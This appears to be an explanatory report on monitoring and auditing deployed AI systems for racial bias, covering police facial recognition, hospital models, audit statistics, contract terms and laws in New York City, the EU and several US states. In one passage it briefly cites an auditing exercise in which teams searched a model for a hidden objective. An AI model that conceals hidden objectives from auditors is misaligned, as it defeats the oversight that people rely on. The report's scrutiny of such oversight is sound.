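The objection deserves some weight, because a lost lead can mean an unsolved rape or murder. But some of the matches lost in the fall from 56% to 14% were false, so we can't tell from those figures how many good leads the police lost. Real camera footage is worse than the laboratory's test photographs, so the loss of correct matches was probably larger than in the test. The police could have estimated the number of good leads lost by having examiners check a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed, and they could have tried a threshold in between. The reversal restored the false matches along with the good ones. Neither the council nor the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, would say what threshold was in use.

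The Home Office relied instead on human review. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that a trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and that police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. The police reissued their guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces were using the system. It had also bought a new algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. Updating the old software might have helped sooner. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec's false match rate for its worst-served group fell from 1.9% in a 2018 update to 0.5% in a 2024 version.

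The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard of the bias only in the week before its statement of December 5, 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. It called this disappointing in that statement, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

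The inspectorate reported in November 2026, and *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 31, 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The rate under the higher threshold was 14%, so police were probably not using that threshold for most of the year. The inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough checks, and that forces did not always record their searches. Human review was the main protection the Home Office had cited a year earlier, and without full records nobody can tell how often it failed.

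On November 4, 2026, the government promised new laws on police use of facial recognition and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Three weeks later, the Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, opened an inquiry into police technology. The committee noted concerns about bias in facial recognition, and that the authorities had abandoned attempts to modernise the Police National Database because the work failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality (*New inquiry*, 2026).

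## Who does the checking and what access they need

A full check for discrimination requires the model's versions and scores, the decisions people made with them, the later outcomes, and the race of the people affected. Different organisations usually hold these records.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see | What they are best placed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, its training data and its outputs for many customers | What customers decided, and what happened to people afterwards | Test every version and combine results across customers |
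| Deployer | Real decisions, outcomes and complaints, and sometimes race | How the model works, and unannounced changes to it | Watch for disparities among its own applicants, patients or users |
| Outside auditor | Whatever a contract or a law grants | Anything outside the agreed scope | Recalculate the results from raw records |
| Researcher | Public outputs, and data that a company agrees to share | Most private systems | Compare companies and publish the results |
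| Regulator | Records it has the power to demand | Problems that nobody reports | Force disclosure and order changes |

Suppose a hospital's sepsis model starts to miss more Black patients in March, the same month the model's provider releases an update. The hospital knows who fell ill but not whether the model changed, and the provider has no record of who fell ill. They need to compare records to connect the update with the missed patients.

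Some deployers don't know who made their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of hospitals. About 70% to 80% had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, but the share unsure where their models came from rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Those unsure hospitals would not know whom to ask for test results.

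Developers of general-purpose models often don't know what customers use their models for unless the customers tell them, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite in their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The provider can also help when a deployer has too few cases to detect a disparity. Suppose 30 Black patients a year fall ill at a small hospital, and the model misses 52% of them but only 40% of ill White patients. Detecting that gap takes about 270 ill patients from each group, which the hospital would need nine years to collect. A provider that combined results from nine such hospitals could detect it in one year. It should also compare the hospitals with each other, because a combined figure can hide a problem at one of them.

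In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, most radiologists wanted the vendor and the healthcare provider to share responsibility for monitoring. Several gave the provider the larger share because it has the primary duty of care to the patient. One said that hospitals can't leave vendors to "mark their own homework". The same reasoning applies to an employer or a lender, since it makes the decision about the person. Whoever does the monitoring, one named person should receive the alarms and have the authority to restrict the system. Otherwise each organisation can assume that another is dealing with the problem.

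### Terms to seek in a contract

A deployer has the most influence over a provider before it signs. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, makes this argument to the leaders who buy AI for hospitals, and supplies sample contract clauses and a checklist to use before buying. These terms would support the checks described so far:

| Term | What to ask for | What it allows |
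|---|---|---|
| Version records | The exact version and settings behind every output | Linking a wider gap to an update |
| Notice of changes | Written notice before the provider changes the model, its filters or its settings, and a period when both versions run | Sending the same stored cases through both |
| Test access | Permission for the deployer and its auditor to send invented cases through the live system | Matched-input tests |
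| Subgroup results | Numbers of people and errors by race, and by race and sex together, for each version | Judging whether the provider's tests apply to the deployer's own population |
| Scores | The score as well as the recommendation | Calibration checks, and a view of people just below the cut-off |
| Warnings | Prompt notice if the provider or another customer finds a disparity | Checking for the same fault |
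| Publication | The right to publish audit results | Scrutiny by people outside the two companies |

Subgroup results should include the number of people used to calculate each rate. If a provider reports a false negative rate of 20% for Black patients, the model may have missed 2 of 10 ill patients or 100 of 500. The true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56% with 10 patients, and from about 17% to 24% with 500. The deployer should also ask where the patients came from and which outcome label the provider used.

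Without such terms, a deployer can find a gap but be unable to explain it, as in Barcelona, where the vendor's matching method was secret. The contract should also set notice periods, because providers can change the ones they publish.

In return, the provider needs data on outcomes from the deployer, because it can't calculate error rates without them. Rao and colleagues say that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. The deployer can often avoid this problem by sending totals for each group, leaving out groups so small that someone could identify a person. Two of the radiologists thought hospitals should get compensation for giving vendors this kind of feedback, such as a discount or paid research time. That seems fair, as long as the compensation doesn't depend on favourable results.

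A small clinic may be unable to get any of these terms from a large company. It can still log the model name and date for every output and rerun a fixed set of test cases. If the company won't allow testing or share subgroup results, the clinic should look for another product before using this one for decisions that could seriously harm people.

### What practitioners told NIST

In *NIST AI 800-4*, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The report combines a review of 87 papers with discussions from three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The last column gives an example of a racial check that would fit each category.

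| Category | NIST's question | Example of a racial check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Error rates for each group every quarter |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Whether outages mostly affect sites that serve one group |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often staff overrule it for each group |
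| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Whether users can get racist content out of a chatbot |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Impact ratios that a law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether small harms to thousands of people fall mainly on one group |

None of the six categories is specifically about discrimination. The subject came up most directly under large-scale impacts, where a participant asked how to tell whether some groups experience more adverse events than others. A company using the categories as a checklist could complete all six without comparing racial groups, so it would have to add that comparison itself.

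Many of the barriers concerned methods. Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. Outcome labels can be late, expensive or unavailable. Logs are hard to combine when parts of a system run in different places, and some employees use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

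Other barriers concerned incentives. Companies are under pressure to release products quickly, and some customers won't pay extra for monitoring. Publishing information about a system can also expose its developer to lawsuits. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies that were exempt from the usual rules on human subjects. Others had trouble hiring people with the right skills.

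Existing techniques, such as control charts and random approvals, can partly solve the problems with methods. The incentives are harder to fix, because a company that doesn't want to find a disparity has little reason to adopt a better way of finding one. The workshops show what experts worry about, but not how many companies face each barrier or which barrier prevents the most monitoring.

### What US hospitals do

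*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024. The figure comes from Huang and colleagues, who used a yearly technology survey by the American Hospital Association, and it covers only hospitals that use machine learning or other predictive models.

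| What hospitals reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after implementation | Not asked | 58.1% |

Besides the 58.1%, about 20% of hospitals in the same survey monitored some or a few of their models. About a fifth of hospitals did not know whether anyone had checked their models for bias.

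Conteh and colleagues add in their review that most of the hospitals that monitored their models had no continuous drift detection. Huang and colleagues' results on model evaluation don't support that claim, because they include no figure for drift detection. The review also attributes a 20.6-point difference in adoption to hospital size, but Huang and colleagues found it for hospitals that used a leading records company. The original study is therefore the better source for these numbers.

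The rise in bias checks from 45% to 56.9% in a year is encouraging, but we can't tell from the survey how good the checks were. "Bias" could cover age or sex as well as race, and a hospital could count a single test done before installation. A separate analysis of more than 2,400 hospitals surveyed in 2023 found that 44% of those using predictive models had checked them for bias on their own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

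The hospital's chief information officer usually answered the survey, and has some reason to present the hospital's practices favourably. Hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. Huang and colleagues gave more weight to responding hospitals that resembled them, but this can't correct for differences missing from the data.

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts. Nearly all knew that models can deteriorate, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them. One hospital began with yearly checks of its models because it had previously checked nothing. Some teams had dashboards that compared results by race and gender, while others only compared a tool's overall performance with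 the published figure, which can miss a racial gap.

People discovered most failures by chance. One laboratory system, which was not an AI model, produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Owens and colleagues suggest that some ignorance is strategic, because an institution may avoid liability for harm it never knew about. Participants also described a fear of being "left behind" if they slowed down to deal with known biases.

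The 21 participants came partly through personal contacts and recommendations, and all did some academic research, so the interviews can't show how common these practices are. Still, if well-funded academic hospitals lack a structured plan, smaller ones probably do too.

### Small and safety-net hospitals

Safety-net hospitals treat many patients who are poor or uninsured, and in the US these patients are disproportionately Black and Hispanic. According to DHInsights, a report by the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, describes a "capacity chasm" in which the organisations that serve the most vulnerable patients are often the least able to evaluate AI. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use such models at all. In Huang and colleagues' data, 40.1% did, compared with 87.9% of hospitals in a health system.

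There are several proposals for closing this gap:

- Runquist sets out a tiered approach, with separate expectations for small and safety-net systems.
- The NAACP report calls for bias audits and a three-tier governance framework, according to Hooper Lundy's *Report Calls for Governance Standards to Address Bias in Health Care AI*.
- Conteh and colleagues want standard procedures, targeted help for hospitals with few resources, and outside certification of developers' products.
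- *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations* proposes a community of practice, in which organisations share what they learn about evaluating AI.

None of this comes with evidence that it reduces disparities. Expecting less of small hospitals is reasonable if it reduces paperwork, but risky if it leaves their patients less protected. Sharing the work seems more promising. A group of hospitals could employ one statistician, use the same log format and combine their totals, which would give them enough patients to detect smaller gaps. The provider could supply the first subgroup results, since it already has the model and the other customers. Each hospital would still have to report outcomes and act on any alarm.

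### What each level of access can establish

Most outside audits start without access to the model. Interviewed in *Opening AI’s black box* (Scheffler, 2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes auditing as systematically probing a system and measuring its outputs without direct access to its internals. With more access, auditors can answer more questions.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What may stay hidden |
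|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether a signal of race changes the answer in test cases | Small differences in score, causes, and effects on real people |
| Scores | How far apart groups are, and who falls just below the cut-off | Why the scores differ |
| Internal model and training data | Which inputs or labels produce the gap, and whether a fairer model would work as well | What staff do with the outputs |
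| Operational records | Actual selection rates, overrides and, if recorded, errors | The cause of a gap inside the model |

Suppose a hiring system recommends everyone who scores above 0.50, and an auditor sends it 1,000 applications, each once under a White name and once under a Black name. If the auditor sees only the recommendations, they find that the recommendation changes in six pairs, three in each direction, which is no evidence of discrimination. If they also see the scores, they find that a Black name lowers the score by 0.02 on average. Few applicants score near 0.50, so the difference has little effect for now. But if many score near 0.60 and the employer raises the cut-off to that level, far more Black applicants will lose a recommendation because of the difference.

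With access to the model itself, the auditor can trace the lower scores to a particular input and test whether removing it helps. The auditor may then find a larger problem in the employer's records of how recruiters act on the model's recommendations. If recruiters interview 50% of recommended White applicants and 35% of recommended Black applicants, most of the gap arises after the model has finished. An auditor with the complete model but no records would miss this.

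Access to training data can matter as much as access to the model. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The exercise did not concern race, but auditors can also spot a biased outcome label much more easily when they can see the data that contain it.

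Any audit can go wrong if the company, deliberately or by mistake, gives the auditor a different model from the one it uses. To check, the auditor can draw 300 past decisions at random from the company's log and run the same inputs again. The auditor should draw the cases personally, because the company could choose ones that match. If every output matches, the two systems probably give different answers in fewer than 1% of cases. If the system's outputs normally vary between identical requests, the auditor should compare the mismatches with that variation.

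### What an audit can guarantee after an update

An audit can take months, and the owner may want to change the model before it ends. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, study what an auditor can still guarantee in this situation. They focus on statistical parity, which for two groups is the difference in selection rates, ignoring its direction:

*μ*(*f*) = |P(*f* selects a person in group 0) − P(*f* selects a person in group 1)|

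In an earlier approach, by Yan and Zhang, an updated model counted as safe only if it gave the same answers as the old one on a set of test cases. The set had to be large enough to reconstruct the model, so the owner could change almost nothing. Ajarra and Basu allow the model to change as long as the audited property stays the same. Their audit works like this:

1. The owner gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions. The auditor doesn't need to know what type of model it is.
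2. The owner also states which models it might switch to. Ajarra and Basu call this set the strategic class.
3. The auditor estimates the current gap and looks for models in the set that have nearly the same gap. Together these form the prospect class.

Weak auditing requires the auditor to find one such model, while strong auditing requires finding all of them and excluding the rest. In both, the auditor chooses a margin of error *ε*, such as 5 percentage points, and a permitted chance of failure *δ*, such as 5%.

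Suppose the audited model selects 60% of White applicants and 48% of Black applicants, and the owner is considering four replacements.

| Model | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Gap (points) | Preserves the audited gap? | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited model | 60% | 48% | 12 | | 0.80 |
| A | 70% | 58% | 12 | Yes | 0.83 |
| B | 20% | 8% | 12 | Yes | 0.40 |
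| C | 48% | 60% | 12 | Yes | 0.80 |
| D | 60% | 57% | 3 | No | 0.95 |

An update can preserve the property and still be worse. Model B keeps the 12-point gap but halves the impact ratio, and model C puts the other group at a disadvantage. Model D fails the check only because it is fairer. An auditor who uses this method should also set a maximum for the gap, record which group it disadvantages, and check the impact ratio and error rates separately.

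The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how varied the permitted updates are. Ajarra and Basu measure this variety with the SP (statistical parity) dimension, which is related to the VC dimension, a standard measure in learning theory. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that a class of models can label in every possible combination. For example, a rule that selects everyone above a cut-off on a single score has a VC dimension of 1. The owner can move the cut-off to select or reject any one person, but can't select someone with a low score while rejecting someone with a higher one. More flexible models can produce many more combinations.

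Ajarra and Basu prove that both weak and strong auditing are possible for any finite list of models. A standard statistical bound shows why a list is manageable. To estimate the gap of every model on a list of *N* to within *ε*, with a chance of at most *δ* that any estimate is further off, the auditor needs at most this many people from each group:

*n* = (2 ÷ *ε*²) × ln(4*N* ÷ *δ*)

With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.05, the audit takes about 3,500 people for one model and 7,200 for a list of 100 models. The number grows slowly because the auditor can run every model on the same people.

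The guarantee fails when the class of permitted models is too flexible. If the class has infinite VC dimension, strong auditing is impossible and weak auditing is sometimes impossible. Roughly speaking, such a class can contain models that agree on every case the auditor has tested but differ widely on untested cases.

The method also protects applicants only if the owner is honest about which models it might use and the applicant pool stays much the same. In practice, a deployer can ask the provider for a short list of planned replacements, test each one on the audit's cases before it goes live, and treat any model not on the list as unaudited.

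### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

A company that pays for its own audit can choose a friendly auditor, limit what the auditor examines, or keep the results private. Paying for an audit doesn't by itself make its findings wrong. The outside researchers pymetrics funded may well have been right about how the company trained its models, but an employer couldn't have learned from their audit how applicants fared in each position.

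Who controls publication can matter even more. British police chiefs knew of the bias in their facial recognition software for more than a year before the public did, so the public could not judge how they responded.

Even where a law requires or licenses auditors, the contract can leave them dependent on the company they examine. These terms would make that less likely:

- **Payment:** the company agrees a fixed fee in advance and pays it whatever the result. A regulator or an industry fund can also choose the auditor.
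- **Scope:** the auditor writes down the groups, measures and units before seeing the results, and chooses which jobs or sites to examine.
- **Publication:** the company gets a set time, such as 60 days, to correct factual errors and start repairs. It can ask the auditor to remove personal data and real trade secrets, but it can't block the findings.

Under Meta's housing settlement, the Justice Department could veto Meta's choice of reviewer. This is weaker than letting the regulator choose, but it prevents a company from appointing whomever it likes.

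Academic researchers have more freedom to publish, but they often depend on companies for data. A researcher who will need a company's records again next year has a reason to soften criticism of it. Researchers who test a public product from outside avoid this problem, but they see only its outputs.

### Combining internal monitoring and outside audits

Deployers that monitor their own systems have better data than outside auditors and can respond faster. They can follow every decision through to its outcome, switch a system off the same day, and keep sensitive records in-house. A yearly audit would be far too slow for a failure like Grok's, which lasted 16 hours.

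Outside audits can help because insiders may not want to look for discrimination, or may not report what they see. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures. Outsiders can also compare companies and question assumptions that a team has stopped noticing, such as its choice of outcome label. But an outside audit covers a limited period and can be out of date after the system's next update.

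A deployer of a high-stakes system should therefore have both, with the outside auditor checking the monitoring as well as the model. Guidehouse's recalculation of Meta's figures is a partial example. A sensible division would be:

| Task | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Track selection rates and complaints | Deployer | Every month |
| Rerun fixed test cases | Deployer and provider | After every change, and every quarter |
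| Compare error rates | Deployer, with version records from the provider | When outcomes are complete |
| Recalculate results from the raw log | Outside auditor | Every year |
| Review alarms and what staff did about them | Outside auditor | Every year, and after a serious incident |

The auditor can also test the monitor by changing some decisions in a copy of the log, so that a 12-point gap opens in a month the deployer doesn't know, and then running the monitor on the altered copy. With 100 applicants a month from each group, the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 20 should raise an alarm after about three months on average. If it repeatedly takes six months or more, the monitoring is faulty even if the hiring system is fair.

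## Legal duties to keep checking and how they have worked

Very few laws require anyone to monitor a deployed system for racial disparities. Anti-discrimination law mostly makes companies liable for discriminating and leaves them to decide whether to check for it. The duties to check in newer AI laws take three forms: a one-off assessment before release or first use, a periodic audit that repeats a set calculation, and monitoring for as long as the system runs.

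| Law | Duty to check for bias | In force |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Periodic: employers need a yearly bias audit of hiring tools | Since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | One-off assessment, then continuing monitoring, mainly by providers | From December 2, 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | None, but employers may not use AI in a discriminatory way | Since January 1, 2026 |
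| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | None, but companies must keep records and report updates | From January 1, 2027 |
| California's employment regulations | None, but an employer's testing counts as evidence | Since October 1, 2025 |
| Title VII (US federal) | None, but employers are liable for disparate impact | Since 1965 |

### What New York City's audit computes

Among laws that require continued checking, New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record. An employer in the city may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

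*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people, the auditor finds the median score for the whole sample and replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

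The median is a poor substitute for an employer's real cut-off. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences between the groups elsewhere in the score range. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants get scores, and 500 of each are above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 160 of them are White, the selection rates are 16% for White applicants and 4% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.25.

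The audit has other gaps:

- **No pass mark.** An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws may apply.
- **No error rates.** Nobody has to find out whether the tool rejects good candidates from one group more often.
- **Only the tool.** As Galdón-Clavell points out, the auditor does not have to examine the rest of the hiring process.
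- **Pooled data.** In some circumstances, an employer can rely on data from other employers that use the same tool, which can hide a gap in its own jobs.
- **No check after an update.** The employer can wait for the next yearly audit even if the model changes the day after the last one.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Even firms that sell these audits want changes. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the audit. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they report problems with the audit's metrics, its data requirements and the groups it covers.

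Missing data on race may be the most serious weakness. The city's guidance does not let auditors fill the gaps with race imputation, so the impact ratio covers only people whose race is on record. Gerchick and colleagues show that tools which appear to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often violate it once the missing applicants are taken into account. This invented example shows how:

| Applicants | White, selected | Black, selected | Impact ratio |
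|---|---|---|---|
| Gave their race | 300 of 600 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Did not give it | 130 of 300 (43%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.46 |
| Everyone | 430 of 900 (48%) | 110 of 300 (37%) | 0.77 |

The audit would report only the first row. Gerchick and colleagues do not know the race of the missing applicants either, so their result shows only what could be true of these tools.

### What the published audits show

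In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

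The results that employers published are mostly favorable, but they are weak evidence that hiring tools in New York are fair, because employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected included 13 different ones, and 96% of the impact ratios in these were above 0.8. About 20% of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups, so the 96% figure must exclude at least some of those.

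Yearly audits could at least have revealed fairness drift, but the city keeps no central collection of reports. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors often replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. The researchers had to save their own copies to compare one year with the next.

### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

Only 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but this does not mean that the other 95% broke the law. The employer itself decides whether its software counts as an automated employment decision tool. The software counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

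1. relies on it alone
2. gives it more weight than any other criterion
3. uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person

Suppose two employers rent the same CV-scoring software. The first interviews everyone who scores above 70, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one because it weights the score at 30%, work experience at 40% and a recruiter's rating at 30%. Job seekers and researchers cannot see these weights.

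Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations, which differ in their legal consequences:

| Why an outsider may find nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Not if it is right |
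| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, but the audit summary still has to be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit but kept the results private | Yes, if it uses the tool |

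The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. The share that had posted an audit would be 50% if 36 employers used one and only 6% if 300 did. Galdón-Clavell describes the 5% as a share of "covered employers", but the study could not establish how many employers were covered.

Keeping quiet may also cost an employer less than publishing an audit. The city can fine an employer between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published impact ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a lawsuit that costs the employer far more. An employer that suspects its tool is biased therefore has a reason to avoid the audit by changing how it weights the score.

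### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints, although most applicants have no way of knowing that a covered tool assessed them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings:

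- The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.
- The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff went through the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.
- The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

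The 17 are potential problems, not proven violations, and several may concern the same company. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the department was missing most of what it could have found in public documents. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools.

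Local Law 144 has produced public data that did not exist before, and other governments can learn from it. But there is no good evidence that it has reduced discrimination. A stronger version would define covered tools by what they do rather than by how much weight an employer gives them, require results for each job, and keep every report in one public database.

### The EU's duty to monitor

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring continuing checks. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and parts of policing. Before release, the provider has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. These include examining the training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination (Article 10).

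Article 72 then requires the provider to run a "post-market monitoring system" in proportion to the risks:

1. The provider writes a monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.
2. It collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources.
3. It uses the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

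Article 72 does not mention race, name a measure or set a frequency for checks. A provider could claim to comply by tracking overall accuracy, which can hide a widening racial gap. That would be a poor reading of the Act, given its rules on bias, but regulators will have to insist that providers compare groups. EU law has no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, as Galdón-Clavell notes, but its equality directives prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. Article 72 also excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces, so a facial recognition provider may never see the most important searches.

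Deployers have a smaller role under Article 26. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is too short for many checks of error rates. For example, a lender that deletes its logs after six months cannot check its predictions against defaults that happen two years into a loan.

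Article 10(5) deals with the shortage of data on race. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, but this provision lets the provider of a high-risk system use it exceptionally where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider has to:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- limit reuse, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and control who can see it
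- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- record why using it was necessary

The permission covers providers, but deployers usually deal with the applicants, patients or borrowers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, as part of a package of amendments. EU lawmakers agreed on the package in May 2026 after negotiating changes to parts of the proposal, so deployers should check the amended text before relying on the permission. Permission to use data on race also does not help if nobody has collected any.

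The same package postponed the main deadline for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, so there is no record yet of how Article 72 works in practice. Gaebler and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to have regular outside audits of their compliance, but that law would not normally cover a hiring system or a hospital's risk score.

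### Illinois and Colorado

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to notify workers when they use it in employment decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, and the use of postcodes as a proxy for race. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure these effects, but an employer will have to check its selection rates to know whether it complies.

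An older Illinois law does require employers to report data on race to the state, but in very few cases. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide who gets an in-person interview must report each year the race and ethnicity of the applicants who do and don't get one. An employer can avoid this duty by having a person take part in the decision.

Colorado has retreated from a duty to check. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, as Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports. The following month, the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new act applies to systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education:

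- **Updates:** developers have to notify deployers within a reasonable time of any update likely to affect the system's outputs materially, including changes to model parameters and default settings.
- **Records:** developers and deployers have to keep records of their compliance for at least three years. Developers' records must include version identifiers and changelogs.
- **Explanations:** within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer has to describe the system's role and explain how to find out its name and version.
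- **Human review:** the person can ask for a review by someone who is trained, has the authority to overrule the decision and does not default to the system's output. The deployer has to offer this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The act does not require anyone to compare racial groups. It does entitle a deployer that wants to check to update notices, which it would otherwise have to negotiate in its contract. But a developer must provide these notices only if it marketed, configured or licensed the system for decisions the act covers. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to screen CVs, in breach of the provider's terms, would not get them.

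In cases under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, the act also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to their share of the blame. Neither can generally use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Most of the act's other duties do not apply to healthcare organisations covered by federal privacy law, except in employment decisions, so the act largely does not cover a hospital's sepsis model.

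Enforcement may be light. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first budget year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time position. The attorney general has said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise is not binding. The Chamber also wants companies to have at least a year to comply after the rules are final. Consumer groups, including EPIC, have asked for stronger rules.

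### California

California's employment regulations do not require bias testing, but since October 2025 they have made it relevant evidence in discrimination cases. A court can consider how recent and thorough the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. This gives employers a better reason to keep checking than a yearly deadline alone does, because an old test, or one that found a gap they ignored, will do little to help their defence.

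According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's privacy rules on automated decisions start to apply on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. The California rules give people rights to information and, in many cases, to opt out, but do not require a yearly audit for racial bias.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from doing "covered" audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Assembly Bill 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*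 (2026).

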